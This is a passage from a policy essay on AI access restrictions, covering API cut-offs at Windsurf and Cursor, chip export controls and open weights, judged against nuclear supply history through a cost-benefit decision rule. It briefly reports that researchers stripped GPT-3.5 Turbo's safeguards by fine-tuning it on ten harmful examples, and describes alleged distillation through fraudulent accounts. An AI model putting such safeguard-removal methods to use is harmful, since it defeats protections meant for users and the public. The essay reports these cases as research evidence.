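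In September 2025 Anthropic, which already denied service in China, also barred any company more than 50 per cent owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operated. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group could not keep its access by promising to limit how it used the models. Zhipu again offered a cheap replacement, and ByteDance removed Anthropic's Claude models from its coding tool that November. Zhipu and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had released strong coding models in July, before the change.

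API access can also help a customer build a substitute through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, some Chinese developers advanced partly by evading the restriction, and better enforcement would have slowed them.

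### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf, an American company that made an AI coding tool, lost access to Anthropic's models because OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy it for $3 billion. In June 2025 Anthropic ended nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf had offered to pay for the full capacity, according to Heath (2025), in *Popular AI apps get caught in the crosshairs of Anthropic and OpenAI*.

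Windsurf's customers could still use Claude with their own API keys, and the company offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf’s Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports* reports that Anthropic blamed limited capacity, which it wanted to reserve for lasting partnerships. The sale to OpenAI then collapsed, and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. Claude then became available on Windsurf again.

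Windsurf had released its first models in May, before the cut-off, so the cut-off did not prompt it to start building its own. It kept developing them after it regained access to Claude, and in October it released a faster one built on an open model. Windsurf may have continued because it expected to lose access again, or because it wanted to spend less on other developers' models.

### What Cursor built, and why

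Cursor, a more popular coding tool, had the same weakness because it resold access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic while both companies competed for its customers. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Au Yeung (2025) quoted a warning that Google might turn off Cursor's model access and make its own version of the product. Investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion by then, but it was losing money.

Cursor released its first model, Composer, in October 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noticed that Cursor had not said whether it trained the model from scratch. He reports that the researcher Sasha Rush avoided the question when asked directly but denied that an earlier preview model came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

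In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush confirms that Cursor started the next version from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Moonshot's licence lets companies adapt the model, but Moonshot asks large commercial users to display the model's name. After outsiders identified the base in March 2026, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

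The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process. Cursor's research team compared possible base models on programming knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of changing information. It then trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code. In the second phase, the team trained the model on coding tasks in a close copy of Cursor's working environment, reinforcing the more successful attempts. The team also used a smaller open model from Alibaba to check that better results in the first phase led to better results in the second.

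Composer 2.5, a later version, used the same base. According to The Decoder, Cursor says its own additional training took 85 per cent of the computing behind the model. If the other 15 per cent was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used almost six times as much computing as Moonshot. Open weights saved Cursor the smaller share of the computing, but they also spared it the research and failed attempts behind the original model, and let it test a base before paying to improve it.

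Fear of losing access was only one of Cursor's reasons for doing this. QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War for AI Coding Dominance* (2026) describes a company meeting on 5 January 2026 with slides titled "War Time". Employees had found over the holidays that Anthropic's newest model could complete whole features with little supervision, which made Cursor's editor less necessary. Anthropic was still supplying Cursor but had become a more dangerous competitor.

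Cost was another reason. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2.5 cost less than $1 per task, while competing models cost up to $11. These are prices to users, so they leave out much of what Cursor spent on training. Suppose Cursor spent $50 million adapting the model and saved $2 on each task it would otherwise have sent to another developer's model. It would recover the money after 25 million tasks, which is plausible for a tool with millions of users. In the decision rule, D would then be negative, because building its own model would be cheaper than buying access. Cursor would then build even if it saw no risk of a cut-off.

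### OpenAI's notice to Cursor and its reversal

| Date | Cursor's models | Owners and suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | First Composer, base undisclosed | |
| March 2026 | Composer 2, based on Kimi K2.5 | |
| June 2026 | | SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agrees to buy Cursor |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5, trained with SpaceX's AI unit | |
| 14 August 2026 | | SpaceX completes the purchase |
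| 28 August 2026 | | OpenAI gives notice |
| 12 November 2026 | | OpenAI extends access |
| 2 December 2026 | | OpenAI and SpaceX announce a new agreement |

OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August 2026 that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX.

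Cursor had 76 days to prepare, compared with Windsurf's five, and it had less to lose. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's models at about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Shah and Kalia of Reuters reported that Anthropic would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, and that Cursor was still talking to OpenAI. Users could also keep using OpenAI's models by supplying their own API keys. European law offered little protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that its rules on changing cloud providers help customers who leave a provider, but not those whom a provider drops.

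The research firm IDC expected the withdrawal to push SpaceX to pair Cursor more closely with its own Grok models, but this was already happening (IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026)). Grok 4.5 was released seven weeks before OpenAI's notice (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as a joint project with SpaceX's AI unit that used trillions of tokens (fragments of text) of Cursor data. Cursor had earlier announced that it and SpaceX were training a larger model "from scratch" with ten times the computing power. Grok 4.5 may be that model, though Cursor's post does not say whether it was trained from scratch.

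Cursor was therefore moving from adapting open weights towards training its own model while OpenAI was still supplying it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* suggested that Cursor might soon stop relying on Moonshot's weights. OpenAI's notice cannot have caused any of this. But SpaceX's purchase of Cursor both provided the computing for larger models and gave OpenAI the right to cancel. Someone who knew only that Cursor had faced a cut-off and had its own model could easily conclude that the cut-off had led to the model, a mistake that is also easy to make about South Africa's enrichment plant.

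OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived instead of carrying out the cut-off, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now carries all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, the most advanced. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX can use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

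It is unclear why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to it. The protections may also have satisfied OpenAI, but the companies have not published them. SpaceX can now offer its customers OpenAI's models alongside its own, so having its own model has not stopped it from buying OpenAI's.

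### Models that only some customers can use

Windsurf and Cursor could replace most of what they lost because several companies sold similar models. A customer who is denied access to the most capable model has fewer options.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to members of Project Glasswing. Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. A bank outside the programme could wait for its software suppliers to fix their products, use a weaker model, or ask to join. OpenAI later made Astra widely available but reserved its most advanced cyber functions for selected users.

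On 12 June that year, the US government imposed a much broader restriction, ordering Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to all users and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

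Customers lost access to the models within days of getting it, and foreign customers could not have prevented this by behaving well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic was releasing Fable models again by September, but both foreign governments and American customers could reasonably have raised their estimates of p after seeing how quickly access could end.

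Such an order gives governments a motive to pay for their own models, but the largest plans are older. The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025, fourteen months before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. New money or earlier deadlines would suggest that exclusion had changed these plans. Neither would quickly produce a model equivalent to Mythos, because a new data centre takes years to build and its owners must then train the model.

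### How close open weights come

Open weights offer less protection against exclusion the further they trail the best closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind on average, using an index that combines many tests. This probably understates the gap for a government worried about exclusion, because the index cannot include closed models that their developers have not yet let anyone test.

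Composer shows how much a customer can add to an open model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. It scored 79.8 per cent on one public coding test, up from 73.7 for Composer 2. Cursor says it matches leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that comparison relies partly on a benchmark Cursor wrote from its own engineers' work. Cursor left the same benchmark out of its published results for Grok 4.5 after discovering that some of its own code had accidentally been included in the training data.

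Composer is also specialised for programming. Cursor could improve Kimi at that one task because it had an unusual amount of information about how programmers work. A health ministry that downloaded the same weights would get Kimi's general abilities, and would need its own data and staff to improve on them. It could keep running that copy if Moonshot stopped publishing models, but the copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

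### Does restricting models weaken safety?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that limits on access can shift risk to where it can't be seen instead of reducing it. Most countries cannot train an advanced model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have AI chips, while the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Open weights are therefore one of the few ways for poorer countries to run capable models under their own control.

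If governments restrict those weights and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects some users to turn to informal channels, others to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to choose providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. Gomes accepts that limits may reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and does not claim that open models are safe or that restrictions always fail.

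The Chinese cases partly support this. When OpenAI blocked its API, many users moved to Chinese companies, and OpenAI could no longer monitor them. But much of Gomes's evidence comes from other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors found a network that had evaded chip controls by smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employers had forbidden. Gomes also cites the two million public models on the website Hugging Face, but developers published them while open release was legal, so their number cannot show how people respond to a ban.

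Restricting a model that has many open equivalents will achieve little, because most users will switch to another. If the model is well ahead of the rest, users will have only weaker tools until competitors catch up. Gomes's argument is therefore much stronger against a block on ordinary chatbots than against the limits on Mythos Preview, which were meant to allow a few months for repairs.

The argument about visibility also supports APIs over open weights, because a provider can see what its API customers do but not what people do with a downloaded model. Regulators who want to keep users where they can monitor them would do better with cheap API access on clear terms than with free weights. Gomes lists monitored cloud services with subsidised access as a possible alternative, but prefers open weights with controls in the chips.

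Gomes replies that closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, through a service that OpenAI sold. This is good evidence that an API is not safe in itself. But OpenAI could screen the training examples or withdraw the service once it knew about the attack, and Moonshot cannot do either for a copy of Kimi on someone else's computer.

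Gomes proposes putting the controls in the hardware. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and check in regularly with a licensing authority. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its functions. Older chips would remain outside these controls for years. Many smaller open models also run on ordinary computers, as Gomes points out, so controls on data centre chips would miss much of the unsupervised use that motivates the proposal.

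Like location checks, such chips could make buyers more suspicious of the supplier. Gomes cites the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could discourage even allied countries from adopting the chips. A country that switched to open weights because it feared losing an API account would then have to worry about losing the use of its chips. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown and would let regional bodies verify compliance. Buyers might accept that more readily than control by the United States alone, but the United States and the chipmakers would first have to agree to share control.

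## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

API access resembles reactor fuel because the customer depends on continued supply. An AI chip is more like a centrifuge, which its owner can keep running. Model weights have no close nuclear counterpart.

| | Reactor fuel | Enrichment technology | AI chips | Model weights | API access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the supplier revoke it after delivery? | Only future deliveries | No | Mostly not, but it can stop new shipments and support | No | Yes, at once |
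| Can the recipient copy it? | No, the reactor uses it up | Yes, with years of work | Only with advanced factories | Yes, almost free | Partly, by training on the answers |
| How long does a substitute take? | Short if others will sell, years for a home plant | Three to five years for a first result, longer for a large plant | Years, perhaps decades | Days for another open model, much longer to train one | Often days |
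| Does the frontier move? | Hardly | Slowly | Within a few years | Within months | Within months, but the provider updates it |
| Can outsiders detect a domestic programme? | Usually | Often, though several stayed secret for years | Factories yes, smuggled chips hardly | Large training sites yes, a running copy hardly | The provider sees use, but not a rival model in training |
| Do others penalise building one? | Rarely | Often | Rarely, though the US withholds machines from China | Rarely, and many governments pay for it | Rarely, though contracts forbid copying |
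| Who else supplies it? | Several countries | Almost nobody openly | Mostly American firms, and Huawei | Many developers | Several companies |

### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares making chips to mining uranium and training a model to enriching it. Both processes are slow and expensive, and governments can potentially monitor them. But a chip is the machine that does the processing, not the material being processed, so the paper also compares a single chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

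Nuclear suppliers sold fuel on conditions but mostly refused to sell centrifuges. The United States sells chips, AI's nearest equivalent of centrifuges, to many countries and then tries to control their use. A reactor regularly needs new fuel, which gives its supplier recurring leverage. A chip supplier has similar leverage mainly because chips go out of date.

Chips are also harder to track than uranium or plutonium because they emit no radiation for inspectors to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can verify how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud. The controls do not give officials these abilities. The American rule of November 2026 relies partly on paperwork. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that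 the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A large data centre is hard to hide. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that 100,000 advanced chips need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Outsiders could probably find such a site more easily than the small plant Argentina hid at Pilcaniyeu, but they could not tell from its power use what it was computing.

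### Old centrifuges and old models

Kemp's work implies that a centrifuge design from the 1960s can still produce bomb material, because the enrichment a bomb requires has not changed, but an AI developer has to keep up with competitors. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, while the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by 2.4 a year since 2016 and by 3.5 a year since 2020. If these trends continued for three years, a developer could reproduce what had been a leading 100 million dollar model for about 4 million, but a new leading model would cost between 1.4 and 4.3 billion. A determined government can therefore reproduce an old model cheaply and still be far behind the leading developers.

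Obsolescence raises D, the decision rule's term for the extra yearly cost of building. Ignoring interest, a billion-dollar enrichment plant that lasts 25 years costs 40 million dollars a year, while a billion-dollar model that its owner must replace after two years costs 500 million dollars a year.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they soon become outdated, while *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) lists stockpiling among the ways Chinese companies can get around export controls. Both can be right, because a stock of chips keeps existing services running for years but does not keep a developer at the frontier. A stockpile therefore protects a government that wants AI for its hospitals against a supply cutoff much better than it protects one competing to build the best model.

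### Copies, commerce and the law

A reactor uses up its fuel, but a country that has downloaded a model can copy it without limit. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas Sastry and colleagues point out that published weights let someone skip training, the most expensive step.

A downloaded model may still be worse than the closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that British and American government institutes tested the cyber skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. On a simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 tasks involving a browser component, it never gained the most serious level of control, while the best closed models did in about twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance.

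Most countries that enrich uranium do so under NPT inspection, and the United States has threatened even allies over sensitive nuclear plants. No comparable treaty covers AI training, and most G20 governments now have budgets for "sovereign AI". Building a model therefore usually carries little penalty, so s is close to zero.

Rival powers may be an exception. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states may sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead through AI. If that threat is credible, s could be very large for such an attempt but near zero for a national language model.

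AI's commercial value gives governments another reason to build their own. Enriched uranium has few uses, but a domestic AI industry might earn money, train engineers and serve languages that foreign companies neglect. These benefits reduce D and can make it negative. A government that builds its own AI for these benefits may not be reacting to suppliers' conditions.

Encryption software and satellite navigation are closer comparisons for some AI goods. American controls on encryption software in the 1990s failed partly because people could copy the software at almost no cost, as they can with open weights. Satellite navigation is more like an API, because the owner can withdraw a service already in use. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service afterwards. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their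 own systems. Fear of denial probably contributed, but the military uses of satellite navigation gave Russia and China reason to build their own even without that fear.

### The decision rule for three buyers

Under the rule, a buyer builds if pL + k is greater than D + s, where L is the loss from one cut-off. The figures below are illustrative and, except for p and L, are in millions of dollars a year.

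| | State buying chips | State holding weights | Firm using an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What building means | Making comparable chips | Training its own model | Adapting an open model |
| p, yearly chance of a cut-off | 10% | 20%, for new releases only | 20% |
| L, loss from a cut-off | 3,000 | 200 | 1 |
| k, burden of conditions | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D, extra cost of building | 2,000 | 300 | 1.4 |
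| s, expected penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pL + k | 400 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Predicted response | Keep buying | Keep and adapt the copy | Switch supplier if necessary |

Suppose a state buys 100,000 chips for 4 billion dollars, which is within the range that *Sovereign by necessity?* gives, and replaces them every four years. Imports then cost 1 billion a year. If home-made chips cost three times as much for the same computing, the extra cost, D, is 2 billion a year. The state keeps buying unless p exceeds 63 per cent. Its installed chips keep working after a cut-off, which limits L at first, but L grows as they age.

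A state that is denied the chips altogether has no conditions to meet, so k is zero, but it suffers the loss every year, so p is 1. The left side rises to 3 billion, and the state builds its own. The rule thus predicts that the Gulf states will accept conditions and that China will build, though China already wanted its own chip industry before the controls.

**A state holding weights** has a copy that nobody can take back, so p, its chance of losing access, is zero for that model. It could still lose access to future releases. If it puts the chance of that at 20 per cent a year and the resulting loss at 200 million dollars, it should pay at most 40 million a year to avoid the risk. Training its own models would cost 300 million more than downloading them, so it doesn't build.

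Commercial benefits could reverse this. If a national model brought in 270 million dollars a year in revenue and other benefits, D would fall to 30 million and the state would build. If those benefits exceeded 300 million, D would be negative and the state would build even if it expected open releases to continue forever.

A cheaper response is to keep copies of good models and buy the computers to run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that running models domestically costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting one costs less than $10 million. It also warns that the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models in July 2026. A country that relies on new releases, or on a foreign website to host them, may therefore face more risk than it expects. Such a country also needs foreign chips.

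Suppose a firm pays 6 million dollars a year for API access. Adapting an open model would cost 5 million a year and running it another 2.4 million (40 per cent of the API bill), for a total of 1.4 million more than the API. If switching suppliers after a cut-off costs 1 million, building would not be worthwhile even if the firm were certain to be cut off once a year.

If the same firm's API bill rises to 10 million dollars, its own model costs 9 million and D becomes −1 million. The firm should then build even if p is zero, which resembles Cursor's position. So as long as a firm can switch easily, the price of access and the amount it uses matter more than the risk of a cut-off.

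Exclusive models are different because the firm has no equal substitute. L is higher, but D may be too high for the firm to build its own. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, international users lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Customers of different cloud companies lost it at the same time because the order applied to Anthropic rather than to the cloud companies. A second model developer therefore protects a firm much better than a second cloud company does.

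### What scholars take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the analogy can still provide useful concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a specific policy may still depend on a feature of nuclear technology that AI lacks. Conditional supply, for example, depends on the buyer needing something from the supplier again.

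Verification is one of the main points of disagreement in the literature Hatz reviews. Many scholars doubt that an agency like the IAEA could monitor software that changes quickly and that anyone can copy. Mauricio Baker argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors focus on chips and if governments develop the methods early enough. His argument is more convincing for large training runs, which need many chips in one place, than for small models that run on ordinary computers.

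Scholars also differ on whom a restriction should target. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments restricted uranium, and to rely on deterrence between great powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes worldwide limits on large training runs, enforced partly through caps and licences built into chips. Keeping chips from terrorists requires most countries to give up nothing, whereas a worldwide limit would bind the countries best able to make their own chips.

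The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is often cited as a warning. Hatz reports Benjamin Boudreaux's argument that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux thinks the NPT later succeeded because both superpowers had become vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. On this view, an AI agreement that preserves one country's lead will not attract its rivals, however well inspectors could verify compliance.

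### Trading AI access for safety commitments

Several scholars propose giving countries access to AI in return for safety commitments. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict supplies to countries outside the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, set rules on its use, and provide a way to share the benefits. Gomes would condition chip exports on safety controls built into the hardware.

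Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" is the most detailed of these proposals. An international agency would set standards for advanced AI and check whether countries enforce them. Countries that met the standards could import the best chips in large numbers, and others could not until they complied. Governments would introduce the system in four phases:

1. Give each advanced chip an identity number and register its owner.
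2. Record every transfer and audit suppliers at random.
3. Require security features in the chips, possibly including location checks or remote shut-off.
4. Withhold large numbers of chips from countries outside the agency's system.

Belfield calls this an NPT for AI, but it is stricter than the NPT's rule on exports to countries outside the treaty. That rule required safeguards only on the exported item, while Belfield's condition covers a country's whole system of AI regulation, which is closer to full-scope safeguards.

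In one respect, however, Belfield asks for less than the United States asked of the UAE in 2009. A country could train its own advanced models under supervision, as Argentina and Brazil kept enrichment when they accepted inspections. The nuclear record suggests that governments with technical ambitions will accept supervision more readily than a promise not to build.

### Retroactive terms, rival suppliers and assured supply

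Belfield's four phases could cause another dispute over retroactive conditions. A country might buy chips when the agreement requires only registration, then learn that future supply depends on inspections and new laws. Argentina and India refused similar changes to their nuclear agreements. Publishing all four phases before the first sale could reduce this risk.

Suppliers would find it harder to promise stable terms for AI than for reactor fuel. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls at least once a year because technology changes quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise computing limits quickly, since better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Suppliers could instead state at the time of sale which terms may change and how much notice the buyer will get.

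For new sales made without a licence, the November 2026 rule requires exporters to tell buyers that serving restricted Chinese customers later would require permission, according to National Law Review. Data centres that already serve these customers had no such warning when they bought their chips, and their 90-day transition is much shorter than the 18 to 24 months the 1978 Act allowed.

Competition between suppliers is a smaller problem for conditions on chips than it was for conditions on nuclear technology. In 1979, Argentina could reject Canada's terms and buy from West Germany and Switzerland. Belfield's agreement needs only a few participants, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips. Huawei could undermine the agreement, but only once it had enough chips to export. The same conditions on ordinary AI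 models would mostly send customers to other developers. The United States has also dropped its export control on advanced model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

Assured supply is the weakest part of Belfield's proposal. Countries that comply would be allowed to import chips, but no supplier would have to sell to them. South Africa doubted in 1978 that joining the NPT would secure its fuel, and the international fuel guarantees that Congress wanted were never set up. American AI policy has given buyers similar reasons to doubt supply. The June 2026 order initially made no exception for allies, and the November rule abolished a programme that let foreign data centres qualify for chips in advance. Holland & Knight notes that the same rule exempts some preapproved organisations in the UAE from licensing, so compliance can still earn better treatment.

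In an AI version of a nuclear fuel bank, participating countries could reserve computing capacity in several data centres and renew the equipment regularly, since stockpiled chips would soon be out of date. As with the IAEA's bank, an official could apply published criteria to decide who qualifies. The reserve would reassure buyers only if the governments hosting it, and the United States as the source of most chips, agreed not to block access.

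Belfield acknowledges that conditions would encourage some countries to develop their own chips, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent them. He replies that existing export controls already encourage countries to develop chips, and that chip independence is years or decades away. This is a reasonable answer for most buyers. He also argues that his agreement would treat China better than denial does, because China could regain access by complying. But China kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington licensed in 2026, so an offer of access might no longer be enough to change its plans.
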